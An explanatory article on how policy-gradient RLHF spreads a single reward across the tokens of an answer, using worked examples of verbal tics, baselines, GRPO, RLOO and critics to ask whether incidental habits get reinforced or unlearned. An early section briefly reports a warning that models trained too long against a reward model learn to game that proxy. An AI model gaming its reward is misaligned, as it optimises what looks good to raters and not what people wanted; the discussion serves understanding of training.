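# How policy-gradient RLHF distributes credit across tokens, and whether the side behaviours it reinforces are later unlearned

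## Training a language model on one score per answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers apply it late in training, when the model can already continue text fluently and usually follow instructions. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a second model gives the answer a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

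The score normally covers the answer as a whole. An answer can be hundreds or thousands of words long, and many of them may not have contributed to a high score, such as a stock opening phrase, a digression, or a restatement of the question. The simplest algorithms make those words more likely along with the words that did contribute. How much credit goes to text that did not affect the score? And does further training remove habits the model picks up this way?

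### The model as a policy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text written so far (together, the prefix), it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

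Reinforcement learning developed around games and robots, and *Lecture 3* of the course attached to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* translates its terms for language models. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's probability distribution over next tokens is the policy. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training. The environment is much simpler than a robot's, since each action only adds a token to the end of the text. The reward arrives once, after the last token.

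According to the same lecture, many RLHF implementations treat the whole response as a single action rather than treating each token as one. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused the reward. It arises only when each token counts as a separate action, because a response treated as a single action receives all the credit.

### Where the score comes from

People cannot score millions of rollouts by hand, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model (usually a language model refitted to output a single number) gives the answers scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the standard recipe turns the gap between them into a prediction of the human choice:

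$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1 point higher than the other answer, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is 73%; if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the predictions. A raw score of 3 is therefore high or low only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

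Annotators in this set-up choose between whole answers and don't mark which sentence decided their choice. The reward model learns from a single preference that combines the effects of, for example, a correct fact, a warm tone and extra length. Some of the uncertainty about which parts of an answer deserve credit therefore arises before policy training begins.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in remarks that Simon Willison quoted in August 2024. He argued that the score tracks what looks good to human raters, which is a proxy for solving the problem, and that developers can't run RLHF for very long before the language model learns to game that proxy.

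### One update

Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the policy writes four answers, which the reward model scores 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. The average score, 1.2, serves as the baseline here, though developers can choose others. Subtracting the baseline from each score gives the advantages, which are +0.9, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.8. The algorithm then raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the last two, scaling each answer's update in proportion to its advantage.

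*Lecture 4* of the same course does this in three lines of code, which average the rewards in the batch, subtract that average from each reward to get its advantage, and multiply each advantage by the log-probability of its answer. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and multiplying a sum by 0.9 multiplies every term in it by 0.9. So if the best of the four answers opens with "Great question!" and then explains how air scatters blue light more than red, the greeting gets the same +0.9 as the physics. (The resulting change in probability can still differ from token to token, for reasons that come out of the gradient formula. It is the multiplier that stays the same.)

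A KL penalty also limits how far the policy drifts from a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, typically the instruction-tuned version. Both models compute log-probabilities for the same text, and the penalty depends on the difference. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 and the frozen model gives it 0.1, the penalty for that token is log 4, about 1.4, times a coefficient that the developer picks. The training loop described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* subtracts this penalty from the reward model's score and uses the result to update the policy. The four scores above are assumed to include this deduction. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

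Early RLHF work mostly followed ChatGPT in using some variant of proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy, and it normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from a partial response. According to the textbook, REINFORCE-style methods later became more popular because they don't need a critic, which saves memory and therefore GPUs. Plain REINFORCE with one reward at the end gives every token in an answer the same credit. In PPO, a critic whose prediction changes partway through an answer gives the tokens before and after the change different advantages, so tokens get the same credit only to the extent that the critic fails to distinguish between parts of the answer.

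### One number for a thousand choices

A rollout of 1,000 tokens contains 1,000 choices but gets only one score. If the score is pass or fail, it carries at most one bit of information about all those choices combined. This is what people mean by a sparse signal.

Any single update is a very noisy guide to which tokens helped, but training still works because it repeats these updates over a great many rollouts. Text that helps appears more often in answers that score above average, so the updates that raise its probability add up.

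Developers can make the reward signal denser. *Q&A 1*, a session of student questions from the same course, lists reward models that grade individual steps of a solution, rewards for correct formatting, and the KL penalty, which applies separately at each token. The session also distinguishes the granularity of the reward from the granularity of the loss. Suppose two answers have the same advantage, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. If the code averages the loss within each answer first, both answers carry equal weight, so a token in the short answer has ten times the weight of a token in the long one. If the code averages over all the tokens in the batch instead, every token has the same weight, so the long answer counts ten times as much as the short one.

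DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training models to reason, uses the second kind of average under the name "token-level" loss. The name can mislead, because the average determines how much weight long answers carry relative to short ones, while the greeting and the physics within any one answer still share a single advantage. *Q&A 1* adds that a single advantage for the whole sequence remains a natural choice when the only reward is whether the final answer is correct.

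### Checkable answers

Much of the recent evidence on these questions comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RLHF. RLVR scores a response by checking whether its final answer matches the known solution or whether its program passes the tests. *Lecture 3* uses either a reward model's score or a verifier's output as the terminal reward, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. A result about how REINFORCE distributes one score across many tokens should therefore hold for both RLHF and RLVR.

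Results about particular habits transfer less well between RLVR and RLHF. If an RLVR verifier checks only the final number, opening a solution with "Great question!" can affect the reward only by changing the answer that follows, and may make no difference to the expected reward. In RLHF, the reward model scores the entire text, so if annotators even slightly preferred greetings, the greeting itself raises the score. It then becomes more common during training because it is rewarded, not because credit was assigned imprecisely.

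Developers can also usefully train for longer with RLVR than with RLHF. Karpathy's warning that runs must be kept short applied to training against a learned proxy, which he contrasted with games, where winning is an objective fact. He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown production-grade reinforcement learning of the latter kind on a language model in an open domain. Developers have since trained reasoning models at scale on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, but his harder examples, such as scoring the summary of an article, still have no simple check. A habit has more time to fade in a long RLVR run than in a short RLHF run, so fading under RLVR is weak evidence that it would fade under RLHF. Some RLVR recipes also drop the KL penalty, which might otherwise help pull a habit back to its starting level.

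### Does irrelevant text cancel out?

Suppose a model has learned to reflect briefly in general terms before starting a task, because doing so often helps. On some prompts the reflections stray to an irrelevant subject, but the answer still scores well. Does the update strengthen the stray reflections too?

If a model writes out reflections that contribute nothing to its answer, REINFORCE still multiplies the log-probabilities of those tokens by the same advantage as every other token in the rollout. A baseline or a critic reduces the noise in the gradient, but may still do a poor job of identifying the text that didn't matter. On this view, credit is spread almost evenly across the tokens, including the irrelevant ones.

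The guess is more accurate for computation that the model never writes out as tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, computes many things in parallel in its internal layers, and only some of them influence the next token. The others don't correspond to any sampled token, so the advantage doesn't multiply them directly. Ordinary backpropagation determines how training changes them, and a computation with little effect on the output receives little gradient.

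Uniform credit also gives a reason not to worry about stray text. If the text is truly unrelated to the task, it should appear in bad rollouts as often as in good ones, and the pushes should then cancel. Suppose a remark about chess appears in the first and last of the four answers about the sky. It gets +0.9 and −0.8, for a net push of +0.1. In another batch it might appear in the top two answers and get +1.1, and in a third it might appear in the bottom two and get −1.1. Over enough batches the average should approach zero. On this view, if chance makes the remark more common for a while, the model will earn no extra reward for it and will eventually unlearn it in training.

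Reinforcement of stray text cancels out only if that text is uncorrelated with the reward, and correlations can easily arise. A model might infer from a prompt that the user supports a certain political party, tailor its answer to that party's views, and include other parts of the party's platform. If the tailored answers score well, training reinforces those other parts too. A common cause could also produce a correlation. Training on questions about bodily autonomy might strengthen a general tendency to think about politics, and with it a tendency to think about gun control, even though none of the prompts mentioned it.

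REINFORCE reinforces content that correlates with reward in the rollouts it samples, even if that content didn't cause the reward. A useless habit can therefore be reinforced because it often appears alongside a useful one. Someone who believes in cancellation can fairly reply that such a habit isn't unrelated to reward, but this concedes most of the worry, since a developer who asks whether a habit is a side effect usually wants to know whether it caused the reward. It is harder to say whether the correlation lasts, because a policy that keeps sampling may in time produce the useful habit without the useless one and so reveal their separate effects on reward.

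One way to test this directly would be to fine-tune a model to think about some topic X before it does anything else, measure its ability on X, train it on an unrelated task Y, and then measure its ability on X again. A rise would suggest that training on Y had reinforced the thinking about X. A fall would be harder to interpret, since training on one task often worsens performance on another for reasons unrelated to credit assignment.

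### Three fates of a habit

"Unlearned" can mean several things. A side behaviour is a habit that training changes although nobody meant to reward it. For example, early in training, a policy might learn to open 30% of its answers by restating the question.

Training may stop reinforcing the habit of restating the question. Once restating no longer goes along with higher scores, updates on average make it neither more nor less likely. A model that restates the question in 30% of its answers by then can continue at that rate indefinitely. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes a case of this kind, in which written-out reasoning loses its link to reward once a model can find the answer without it.

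The habit may instead drift. Once training stops reinforcing it, the average push is zero, but each update uses a finite batch, in which the positive and negative pushes rarely cancel exactly. The habit's rate can therefore change, perhaps to 45% or 10%, for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. If it drifts downwards, a single training curve will look just like unlearning.

Training removes a side behaviour, such as restating the question, only if the updates make it less likely on average. This could happen if restating the question lowers the reward, for example by using up a limited number of tokens, or if a penalty pulls the policy back towards a reference model that rarely did it.

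A lack of reinforcement doesn't by itself make an action less likely. In *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents*, the essayist Gwern proposes a warm-up without rewards at the start of each training episode, and writes that a warm-up action that achieved nothing, "lacking any reinforcement[,] becomes slightly less likely to happen". That may be what happens in practice, but something else has to lower the probability. Rewarding other actions could do this, because the probabilities at each step sum to one, so if reward makes the other actions more likely, the idle action must become less likely.

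Repeating a training run with different random seeds helps to distinguish random drift in a habit's frequency from its removal by training. Drift should make the habit more common in some runs and less common in others, while consistent training pressure against it should make it less common in nearly all of them.

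## How a policy gradient treats tokens that did not matter

Papers that propose finer credit assignment often begin by criticizing the shared multiplier. *InT*, on training models to reason, says that correct steps in a failed answer become less likely along with the mistakes. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, criticizes the credit that generic templates and formatting phrases receive.

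The complaint is accurate about the multiplier but misleading about the average effect of training. If a token makes no difference to the expected reward, the average update to its probability is zero, as a few lines of algebra show.

### From expected reward to token updates

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the response, and $h_t$ for the prefix before token $t$. The policy $\pi$ depends on the network's weights, $\theta$. The probability of a whole response is the product of its next-token probabilities, which is where Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, also begin:

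$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid h_t)$$

Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(y)$. Changing the weights changes how often each response comes up but leaves the reward of any given response alone, so the gradient only has to act on the probabilities. Nobody can sum over all possible responses. But $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and this identity turns the sum into an average over responses that the policy samples:

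$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

The last step uses the fact that the log of a product is a sum of logs. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the average unchanged, provided $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled tokens. With the advantage $A=R-b$, one rollout gives the estimate

$$\hat g=A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)$$

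*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this rule and the name REINFORCE. Williams's version for tasks with a single reward at the end adds up a term for each time step and multiplies the total by that reward. He proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. He also found the method especially slow in simulations, which he thought unsurprising because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

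Treating the response as one action does not avoid the problem. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, writes the estimator both ways, with the response as one action and with each token as its own action, and the two formulas are identical when the only reward arrives at the end. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contrasts instruction tuning, which updates the model token by token, with RLHF, which tunes whole responses. This is a fair description of the two objectives, but the response-level signal still reaches the weights as a sum of token-level terms.

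### The average update to one token

At its last step the network gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a number, the logit $z_v$, and converts the logits into probabilities $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. Differentiating the log-probability of the sampled token gives the update to each logit (leaving out the learning rate):

$$\Delta z_v=\begin{cases}A\,(1-p_v) & \text{if the policy samples } v\\ -A\,p_v & \text{if it samples another token}\end{cases}$$

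Reinforcing a good answer raises the logit of each token in it and lowers the logits of the other tokens possible at that position. If an answer about the sky scores well without opening with "Great question!", the update makes "Great" a less likely opening. People who worry about uniform credit usually overlook these good answers that lack the useless text.

Now average over everything the policy might sample from the prefix $h_t$ onwards. The policy samples $v$ with probability $p_v$, so the factor multiplying $A$ averages to zero by itself, and only its covariance with the reward survives:

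$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v\mid h_t]=\mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\mathbf{1}[y_t=v]\,\big|\,h_t\big)=p_v\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,\,y_t=v]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t]\big)$$

The bracket on the right is the average reward when $v$ comes next, minus the average reward from that prefix whatever comes next. If $v$ makes no difference, the bracket is exactly zero. ($R$ here includes the KL deduction, so a token can leave the reward model's score unchanged and still cost something.)

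Training can make a wrong token less likely even when every sample that contains it gets a positive advantage. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model that writes a database query in which only the selected column is wrong. The query earns enough credit on other criteria to outweigh the penalty for the error, so the whole query, including the wrong column, gets a positive advantage. Suppose the policy picks the wrong column half the time, queries with the wrong column get a total reward of 2 and queries with the right one get 3, and the baseline is 1.5 because other attempts went wrong earlier. Sampling the wrong column gives an advantage of +0.5 and raises that column's logit by 0.25, while sampling the right column gives an advantage of +1.5 and lowers the wrong column's logit by 0.75. The wrong column's logit therefore changes by −0.25 on average, and the policy becomes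 less likely to pick it.

This only works if the policy samples the right column reasonably often. If it almost never does, the rollouts contain almost no comparisons between the two.

### Sampling as a randomised experiment

A covariance is usually poor evidence of cause. People who take vitamins may be healthier because health-conscious people buy vitamins. A clinical trial gets around this by letting a random number decide who takes the pill, and a policy that samples its own text does the same thing at every token. The prefix fixes the probabilities and a random number generator picks the token. Nothing outside the prefix can influence both the pick and the later reward, so the covariance given the prefix measures a causal effect. Splitting the formula above shows it more plainly:

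$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v\mid h_t]=p_v(1-p_v)\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,\,v]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid h_t,\,\text{not }v]\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the effect of writing $v$ instead of what the policy would otherwise have written. The factor in front is largest when the policy writes $v$ half the time, just as a trial is most informative when both groups are the same size.

A token's effect here means its effect under the current policy, including its influence on the tokens that follow. If a greeting leads the policy to write a friendlier explanation, and the explanation scores better for that, the greeting gets credit for the improvement, even if a better policy would have written the friendly explanation without any greeting.

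The experiment also measures effects on the score, and the score may not reflect what people wanted. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) argues from theorems and experiments that preference training makes models give weight to every feature that correlates with true value in the training data. The paper finds that this happens even with unlimited data and no mislabelled comparisons. This doesn't contradict the covariance result, because nobody randomised the features of the answers in a preference dataset one at a time. If the friendlier answers in the dataset were also more accurate, a reward model can learn to score friendliness for its own sake. When a policy trains against that reward model, the experiment will correctly measure that friendliness raises the score.

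### A decisive choice and a verbal tic

Suppose a response has two uncertain points. The first is a decisive choice, such as which formula to use, which the policy gets right half the time. The second is a verbal tic, such as the word "basically", which the policy writes with probability 0.2 regardless of that choice. The reward is 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong, so with a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is +0.5 or −0.5. Each point has two options, so it needs only one logit, and the update rule is the one Williams gives for a unit with a yes-or-no output.

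| Choice | Tic | Probability | Update to the right choice's logit | Update to the tic's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | present | 0.1 | +0.25 | +0.4 |
| right | absent | 0.4 | +0.25 | −0.1 |
| wrong | present | 0.1 | +0.25 | −0.4 |
| wrong | absent | 0.4 | +0.25 | +0.1 |

The right choice's logit rises by 0.25 with every rollout, because a success reinforces that choice and a failure penalizes the alternative. The tic's updates average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single rollout can still move the tic's logit further than the choice's, because the policy rarely writes the tic, and a rare token gets a larger update when it appears.

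Now suppose a batch holds only four rollouts, two right and two wrong, and the tic happens to fall in both right answers and neither wrong one. Its updates are +0.4, +0.4, +0.1 and +0.1, which average 0.25, the same as for the decisive choice. Nothing in these four answers and their rewards shows which of the two features earned the reward, and the gradient doesn't distinguish them either.

In a batch with two right and two wrong answers, the chance of this pattern is $0.2^2\times0.8^2$, or about 2.6%. But an answer can contain many optional habits. Out of 100 independent tics like this one, two or three would on average appear in both right answers and neither wrong one, and so look fully decisive. On average, just as many would appear in both wrong answers and neither right one, and get −0.25.

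### How many rollouts, and how long

Averaging over $n$ rollouts divides the standard deviation of the tic's gradient by $\sqrt n$, to 0.1 with four rollouts, 0.02 with 100 and 0.002 with 10,000. The expected gradient on the decisive choice stays at 0.25. The gap widens over a training run. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 rollouts, the policy goes from making the right choice 50% of the time to about 87%, while the tic's rate typically ends about one percentage point above or below its initial 20%.

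These numbers are for a response with only one tic, and irrelevant text takes more rollouts to cancel when the tic can occur in more places. Suppose the response has 100 such places, all governed by the same logit. The random pushes from these places add up, so the standard deviation per rollout grows by a factor of $\sqrt{100}$, from 0.2 to 2. It then takes 64 rollouts to reduce the noise in the tic's logit to 0.25, the size of the decisive choice's update. With 10,000 places, it takes 6,400. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a range of 500 to more than 30,000 tokens for a single chain of reasoning.

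The noise can grow faster than this. Jang splits the variance of the whole estimate into one term per token plus a covariance for every pair of tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 variance terms and 499,500 covariances, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length. This growth depends on the length of the response and is the same whether each token or the whole response is treated as an action. Jang published the note to correct his earlier suggestion, made on a podcast, that treating tokens as separate actions caused the growth. In the tic example the covariances are zero, because the advantage is always 0.5 in size and only its sign varies. Quadratic growth requires the size of the advantage to depend on which tokens occur together. With real rewards it may well do so to some extent, so the growth in practice could be between linear and quadratic.

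Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that giving each response a single score causes high-variance gradients and unstable training on long responses. But they warn that splitting a noisy human preference into token-level rewards can amplify the noise instead of removing it.

An average update of zero also doesn't guarantee zero net change in any particular run. Williams discusses the simplest two-action version of the algorithm, which has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on the worse action even though the expected update always favours the better one. Chance can push a probability so close to 0 or 1 that the policy effectively never samples the alternative again, so later rollouts can't correct the mistake. A neutral tic can become fixed this way more easily, because no expected update opposes it.

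### Whether the tic comes before or after the choice

So far the tic has been independent of the choice. Now suppose that it comes after the choice, and that the policy writes it in 40% of answers after a right choice but only 10% after a wrong one, perhaps because "basically" goes more naturally with a confident explanation. At the start, when half the choices are right, the tic appears in 25% of answers. Answers that contain it are right 80% of the time, compared with 40% for answers that don't.

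The tic's expected credit is zero, even though it strongly predicts success in these rollouts. The reward is 1 after a right choice and 0 after a wrong one, whether or not the policy then writes "basically". The correlation comes from comparing answers with different prefixes, whereas the gradient depends on how reward differs between continuations of the same prefix.

The tic still becomes more common. Its overall rate is 37% when training has brought the choice to 90% right, and it approaches 40% as the right choice becomes certain. The probability of the tic after a right choice hasn't changed, but the policy makes the right choice more often. A model can therefore use a phrase increasingly often during training without the phrase receiving any systematic credit. To find out whether it received such credit, a researcher has to hold the prefix fixed and compare the phrase's probability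 there before and after training.

Reversing the order changes the result. Suppose the policy writes the tic first, in 25% of answers, and then chooses correctly 80% of the time after writing it and 40% of the time otherwise. Every combination of tic and outcome is as frequent as before, so the log would look the same. But the tic's expected update is now $0.25\times0.75\times(0.8-0.4)=0.075$ per rollout, because under the current policy writing the tic improves the odds of a correct choice. An opening like "Let me check this carefully" could work this way, since the policy may behave differently after it even though it contains no information about the problem. The opening gets credit only until the policy is equally reliable without it.

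When the tic comes after the choice, the noise in its update is avoidable in principle. Jang points out that rewards arriving before a token can't depend on it and only add variance, so a better estimator credits each token only with the rewards that follow it. If the environment gave all its reward at the choice, before the tic, this estimator would make the tic's update zero in every rollout. This is rarely possible with language models because, as Jang says, whether an answer is helpful or passes its tests is usually a property of the complete text.

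### Shared weights and borrowed rollouts

The example gave the tic its own logit, but a real network computes its logits at every prefix from the same weights. In a long response, the policy produces nearly every prefix only once, so each of the randomised experiments has a single sample. Training works only because the shared weights pool evidence from similar prefixes.

Pooling doesn't spoil the result for the tic's own terms. Each has an expected value of zero, and so does their sum. The trouble comes from the other tokens. When the policy samples a decisive token $y_t$ at prefix $h_t$, its term in the gradient changes the tic's logit at some other prefix $h'$ by approximately

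$$\Delta z_{\text{tic}}(h')\approx \eta\,A\;\nabla z_{\text{tic}}(h')\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The dot product is large if the same weights help to produce both tokens. Suppose "basically" and the correct formula are both typical of textbook prose, and training strengthens whatever in the network produces textbook prose. The tic then becomes more common, and more rollouts won't average this away, because the decisive token's push is systematic. The model that trains on bodily autonomy and ends up readier to discuss gun control would be a case of the same thing. How strong such spillovers are is a matter for measurement, since the algebra only shows that nothing forces them to be zero.

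Because the model uses the same weights at every prefix, an update that reinforces a tic by chance in one batch can also change the tic's probability at prefixes that weren't in the batch.

The other assumption behind the experiment is that the policy being updated is the one that generated the text. PPO typically makes several updates with the same rollouts, so the policy has changed by the later ones. Suppose it used the tic at a rate of 0.2 when it generated the rollouts and has since drifted to 0.3. The factor multiplying the advantage now averages 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 instead of zero. If the average advantage in the batch is +0.1, the neutral tic gets an expected push of −0.01, back towards its old rate. If the average advantage is negative, the push is away from the old rate. Multiplying each token's term by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects this, but PPO limits the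 effect of that ratio, so its correction is only partial.

Tokens in rollouts from an earlier version of the same policy were sampled at random with known probabilities, but human-written text has no such known randomness. If expert annotators both know more and greet more warmly, warm greetings will predict quality even after the same prefix, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce the false impression that the greetings improve the response.

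### Tokens that are nearly certain

Tokens with the same multiplier can have their logits changed by different amounts, because the change also depends on the factor $1-p_v$. In the earlier example, the good answer about the sky opened with "Great question!" and had an advantage of +0.9. If the policy opens with "Great" 30% of the time, the update raises that token's logit by $0.9\times0.7=0.63$. After "Great", the probability of "question" is perhaps 0.98, so its logit rises by only $0.9\times0.02=0.018$.

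In a stock phrase, nearly all of the learning happens at the token where the policy could still have written something else. The policy was already almost certain to write the other tokens, so they contribute little. The same is true of most of the grammar and spelling in a long response. Counting the tokens that share the advantage therefore overstates how much behaviour the update could change.

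For a given effect on the reward, the expected change in a token's logit is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.25 for a token at 50% and about 0.01 for a token at 99%. Converting the logit change into a probability change multiplies by the same factor again, so the probability of the 99% token changes about 1/640 as much. This slows the removal of a harmful habit as much as the growth of a neutral one. If a useless phrase lowers the reward slightly but the policy writes it 99% of the time, only one rollout in a hundred omits it and provides a comparison.

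### Computation that never becomes a token

The gradient formula shows which of the network's computations uniform credit can reinforce. Without the formula, uniform credit might seem to reinforce whatever the network was computing when it produced a good answer. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on what reward does to a trained agent, describes reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network".

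A standard language model is random only at the moment when software draws a token. Everything before the draw is a fixed calculation from the prefix and the weights. Williams analyses this arrangement, a network with random outputs and deterministic units inside it. The outputs follow the REINFORCE rule, which measures how their variations correlate with reward. For the units inside, nothing has to be discovered by trial, because backpropagation can work out exactly how each one affects the outputs. For an internal activation $u$, the update depends on

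$$A\sum_{t}\frac{\partial\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)}{\partial u}$$

If changing $u$ slightly wouldn't alter the probability of any sampled token, every term in the sum is zero, however large the advantage that multiplies it. An unwritten thought about chess that affects no output therefore gets neither credit nor noise, though it can still change if training alters weights it shares with something useful. A written digression about chess, by contrast, gets a push of random sign in every rollout, and these pushes cancel only through averaging.

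Few internal computations are likely to be this isolated. The transformer's attention layers let later positions draw on earlier ones, so an activation near the start of a response can affect tokens hundreds of places later, and its gradient sums all of those effects. If the activation affects only tokens that don't matter, it receives noise that averages to zero, just as the tic does. If it helps to produce a decisive token, training strengthens it on average. Suppose that, while explaining why the sky is blue, a model registers internally that the user writes "colour" with a *u*. A high score for the explanation reinforces that computation only if the computation changed the odds of some word in the answer, perhaps the spelling of "colour".

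## What a baseline changes and what it leaves alone

In the tic example, the baseline was the average reward, 0.5, and the updates for and against the tic cancelled on average. They would also have cancelled with any other constant baseline, such as 0 or 40. The baseline affects how much individual updates vary, and some work on simpler problems shows that it also affects which path training takes. It can't give a neutral habit any credit on average, though some of the divisions usually applied with it can.

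### Why the average update stays the same

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward takes $b\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)$ away from each token's term in the gradient. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, prove token by token that this piece averages zero. Since $b$ is the same whichever token comes next, it moves outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big]=b\sum_v \pi(v\mid h_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(v\mid h_t)=b\,\nabla\sum_v\pi(v\mid h_t)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

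The probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one whatever the weights are, so changing the weights can't change the sum.

The proof holds when $b$ depends on the prompt, the prefix, and other answers that the policy sampled independently. It does not hold if $b$ depends on $y_t$ or on the text after it, because that text depends on $y_t$. In the extreme case where each answer's baseline is its own reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

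### The tic without a baseline

Changing the baseline in the tic example, where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, gives these updates to the tic's logit:

| Choice | Tic | Probability | Baseline 0.5 | No baseline | Baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | present | 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.8 | 0 |
| right | absent | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| wrong | present | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| wrong | absent | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
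| average | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| variance | | | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without a baseline, training pushes up every token of a right answer and does nothing to the tokens of a wrong one, so it never pushes down a tic that the policy wrote. The tic need not become more common, because right answers without it each lower its logit by 0.2, and they are four times as frequent as right answers with it.

Without a baseline, the variance of the tic's update doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, so training needs twice as many rollouts to average out the noise equally well.

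Omitting the baseline can add much more noise in RLHF, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Suppose the reward model gives right answers 11 and wrong ones 10. The gap is the same as before, but without a baseline the variance of the push on the tic is about 17.7, and it takes roughly 280 rollouts to bring the noise down to 0.25, the size of the average push on the decisive choice. A baseline of 10.5 reduces the variance to 0.04.

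### The baselines in use

| Baseline | What the method subtracts | Average update | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | the reference case | none |
| Running mean | the average reward so far in training | unchanged | none |
| Greedy response (ReMax) | the score of an answer built from the likeliest token at each step | unchanged | one more answer per prompt |
| Leave-one-out (RLOO) | the average score of the other answers to the same prompt | unchanged | several answers per prompt |
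| Group mean (GRPO, before it divides) | the average score of all $G$ answers to the prompt | smaller by a factor $(G-1)/G$ | several answers per prompt |
| Whole-batch mean | the average score of all $N$ answers in the update | smaller by a factor $(N-1)/N$ | none |
| Learned critic | the reward that a second network predicts from the prefix | unchanged, if the method only subtracts it | training the second network |

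The running mean and the whole-batch mean take little compute, but they give easy and hard prompts the same baseline. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 90% and the other half 10%, so both baselines are near 0.5. The tic's variance is then 0.04 on every prompt. A baseline that matched each prompt's success rate would reduce it to 0.0144.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists ReMax among online methods. For each prompt, ReMax generates one extra answer by greedy decoding and uses its score as the baseline. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the baseline can't depend on which tokens the policy sampled for the answer being evaluated.

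REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) calculates its baseline from answers already sampled for training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes how each answer's reward is used in the baseline for all the others. The best of the four answers about the sky scored 2.1 and the other three averaged 0.9, so its advantage is +1.2.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, subtracts the mean of the whole group instead. The original sky example used this baseline and gave the best answer an advantage of +0.9. The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which the proof doesn't allow, but this is harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the group-mean advantage always equals the leave-one-out advantage times $(G-1)/G$. In the sky example, that is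 1.2 × 3/4 = 0.9. Every answer's advantage shrinks by the same factor, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

A critic is the only one of these baselines that can change partway through an answer. If the tic comes after the choice, a perfect critic would predict a reward of 1 or 0 by the time the policy reaches the tic, so the advantage and the noise there would both be zero. A poor critic removes less noise or even adds some, but subtracting its prediction still introduces no bias.

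Besides subtracting a baseline, PPO usually replaces part of the actual reward with the critic's later predictions. This lowers the variance further but lets the critic's errors bias the average update. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on human preferences, the reward fell steadily as they relied more on the critic's predictions. They argue that variance is a smaller problem here than in games or robotics because a policy that starts from a well-trained language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

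### Equal variance, different learning paths

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether baselines that give the same variance are interchangeable, as they would be if variance were all that mattered. The tests used bandits, problems in which each episode is a single choice among fixed options. The variance of the updates is a quadratic function of the baseline, so a baseline 0.5 above the variance-minimizing value gives the same variance as one 0.5 below it.

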